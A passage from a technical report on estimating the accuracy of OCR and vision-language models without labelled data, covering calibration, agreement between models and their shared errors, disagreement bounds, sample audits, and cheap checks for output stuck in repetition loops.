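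Ferdous also tried temperature scaling, which adjusts all confidence scores with a single number fitted on labelled data. This reduced the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 0.090 to 0.002 on clean photographs, but increased it from 0.650 to 0.756 in severe darkness. The model was probably slightly underconfident on the clean photographs, so the correction raised its confidence on the dark ones as well.

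In a larger test on VLMs, Mohammad and Younis compared nine label-free methods, including ATC and agreement between models, as ways of choosing the best model for new images. When overlaid text denied that a visible object was there, the model chosen by confidence had an error rate more than 40 points above the best model's. Misled models often stayed confident. Confident errors can also ruin accuracy estimates, although estimating a model's accuracy is a different task from choosing the best model.

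### Agreement between systems

Comparing the outputs of different systems could reveal errors that one system makes confidently. If two systems are equally accurate, make errors independently and never produce the same wrong text, they agree only when both are right. Their accuracy is then the square root of their agreement rate, so 81% agreement implies 90% accuracy.

Shared errors make this estimate too high. Suppose each system gets 100 of 1,000 fields wrong, and in 60 of those fields both write the same wrong text. They agree on 920 fields, which would imply about 96% accuracy, although each system's true accuracy is 90%. About 6.5% of the fields they agree on are wrong.

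*Consensus Entropy* assumes that correct transcriptions converge and wrong ones diverge. In a test on 1,000 PDF pages that people had scored for quality, comparing a transcription with one from a second VLM gave an F1 score of 48 to 51 for sorting pages by quality, while asking that VLM to judge the transcription gave 36 to 40. Even the higher scores leave many pages in the wrong group, and GPT-4o was better at recognising nearly perfect pages when it judged the transcription than when it provided a second one for comparison.

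*VERDICT* (2026) found that agreement worked much better on drawings of chemical structures. A randomly chosen correct reading had more systems agreeing on it than a wrong one about 92% of the time, compared with 67% for one system's confidence. Accepting a result only when at least three systems agreed cut the error rate by a factor of 11.8 on one dataset but only 1.8 on another. An office therefore can't assume that the improvement measured on one collection will hold for the next.

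Agreement between models can give a nearly perfect estimate of accuracy when their errors are scattered. *Orientation Reading by Production Vision-Language Models on Optotype Charts* (2026) asked four VLMs which way the symbols on eye charts pointed. One configuration of GPT matched the consensus on 97.2% of symbols and was correct on 97.0%, while one of Gemini matched on 44.2% and was correct on 43.0%. Across the eight configurations, the correlation between agreement and accuracy was 0.998, though this is slightly inflated because each model helped form the consensus it was compared with. However, on a chart where every symbol pointed right, the models shared a tendency to answer "right", so their agreement was not good evidence that they could see the symbols.

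Models share many more expectations about words than about eye-chart symbols. For example, three leading VLMs all read the same misspelt signs as if they were spelt correctly. A smudge makes such shared errors more likely, because two models that have learned the same common phrases may fill the gap with the same word. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models often gave the same answer when both were wrong, and that this was more common among accurate models. Using two better models may therefore make their agreement less informative about the errors that remain.

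Even quite different systems share some errors. In *Combining Synthetic and Real Data for Low-Resource Historical OCR* (2026), two VLMs and a small conventional recogniser read 753 images of Manchu words. They made 28, 32 and 34 errors. If these errors had been independent, there would have been about a 5% chance of all three systems misreading even one of the same words. They all misread seven, and on six of those they gave the same wrong answer. All three agreed on 686 words, so just under 1% of the agreed answers were wrong. A majority vote made 13 errors, compared with 28 for the best single system, and almost half of the 13 were the six shared wrong answers.

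Running the same model twice is a much weaker check because it can repeat its errors. *Practice in Text, Act in Pixels* (2026) found that when a small VLM misread the same text twice, it gave the same wrong reading in 98.9% of cases. Independent errors at the same rate would have matched in 45.6%.

Disagreement is easier to interpret because it sets a minimum on the average number of errors. If two transcriptions differ by 100 edits, they contain at least 100 errors between them, or an average of 50 each, because correcting the first and then reversing the corrections to the second turns the first into the second. *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026) compared two OCR programs on 400,000 scanned pages with no reference text. On letters, memos, emails and résumés, the programs typically differed on 8% to 11% of characters, which implies an average error rate of at least roughly 4% to 5%. On news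 articles and scientific papers, they differed on 64% to 71% of characters but shared 49% to 71% of their words. Much of that difference came from the order in which the programs read the columns, and an office that needs only individual fields should not count that part as misread text.

Comparing two transcriptions can't give a maximum error rate, because they can be identical and both wrong. Pairing a VLM with an older recogniser should reduce the errors they share, since Karamolegkou and colleagues found that VLMs make some errors that older recognisers don't. But if the scanner has already replaced a 6 with a crisp 8, as a Xerox scanner did, both would read an 8.

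Checking a random sample of the answers on which the systems agree can reveal shared errors. *When Multi-LLM Agreement Misses Shared Errors* (2026) did this with text from company filings. Four language models judged whether each filing stated a particular debt threshold. In one group of 50 filings, all four models found no threshold, but people who read the full filings found one in every case. The same rule for choosing which documents to read had applied to all four models, and their agreement did not reveal its effect. OCR systems can likewise make shared errors if an office shrinks or crops every image before sending it to them.

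### Output stuck in a loop

Some failures are visible in the output alone. For example, a VLM may repeat a phrase until it reaches its token limit. *DharmaOCR* (2026) explains that each repetition makes the next one more probable. According to *HunyuanOCR-1.5* (2026), loops and overlong output typically appear when an image is uncertain or unlike the training data. A rising loop rate can therefore be an easy-to-measure sign that the images have become harder.

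FineBooks' *BHL OCR Leaderboard* shows how common loops are on old books. FineBooks is a collaboration between the AI platform Hugging Face and the research group EleutherAI to improve the text of public domain books. Its test has 2,165 expertly transcribed pages from six natural history volumes in the Biodiversity Heritage Library. Van Strien (2026) reports in *Three cheap checks for OCR output stuck in a loop* that 19 of the 26 models on the November 2026 version looped on at least one page, and the worst looped on more than 6% of pages.

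His first check looks for pages whose outputs tie for the longest in a batch. Outputs stuck in a loop all stop at the same token limit, while normal outputs rarely tie for longest. If the office knows the limit, it can count the tokens in each output instead. If it has only the saved text, it can compress the last 500 characters of each output and flag the page if they shrink to less than 30% of their original size, because repetitive text compresses far more than ordinary prose. The table shows results on the leaderboard's pages.

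| Check | Pages found | Normal pages wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Shared maximum, with the server's token counts | 768 of 768 | 0 |
| Shared maximum, with tokens recounted from saved text | 719 of 749 | 0 |
| Known limit, with tokens recounted | 721 of 749 | 0 |
| Compression of the ending | 736 of 749 | 51 of about 40,000 |

The compression result slightly overstates the check's accuracy, because van Strien chose the cut-offs on the same data. On a second set of 7,650 outputs, the check found 392 of 412 loops and wrongly flagged 75 outputs. Most of the false alarms he examined were tables with padding or empty cells, but rows of dots on an index page can also trigger false alarms. The check misses loops that count upwards, because the numbers change with each repetition.

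Reaching the token limit does not prove a loop either. In a set of historical newspapers, 190 pages reached the limit, but fewer than half had looped. The others contained more text than the limit allowed. Those pages need a higher limit, while a looped page needs another attempt or a different model.

A loop rate is also hard to compare with a test score, because tests treat loops differently. If a 2,000-character page ends in a loop of 68,000 characters, its CER is about 3,400%, and one such page in 100 raises the average by about 34 points. BDRC's *Tibetan OCR Leaderboard* caps each page at 100%, so the same page would add at most one point. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) excluded loops from its accuracy figures, which removed 333 of 500 answers for Qwen2.5-VL-7B on one test. An operator who used the remaining accuracy as a forecast would overlook failures on two-thirds of the images.

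Loop checks miss a wrong digit, a missing line or a false name in an otherwise normal page. Software that looks for misspellings has a similar limit. OCRerrcr, a small model described in *Common Corpus* (2025), estimates OCR errors from the text alone and can mark "irom" as a mistake for "from". But the text alone would not show that "López" was wrong if the page said "Pérez". Loop checks can also miss text in the wrong alphabet, although a simple check of the script would catch it. In *GlotOCR Bench* (2026), which covers many unfamiliar scripts, models wrote in the wrong script 68.4% of the time and returned nothing only 6.0% of the time.

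On a blank page from an 1881 entomology journal, the model OvisOCR2 wrote "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog" 1,490 times. All the loop checks are designed to catch this kind of repetition. Three other models wrote the same sentence once on a blank page and then stopped, so their outputs would pass a loop check and agree perfectly when compared with each other.
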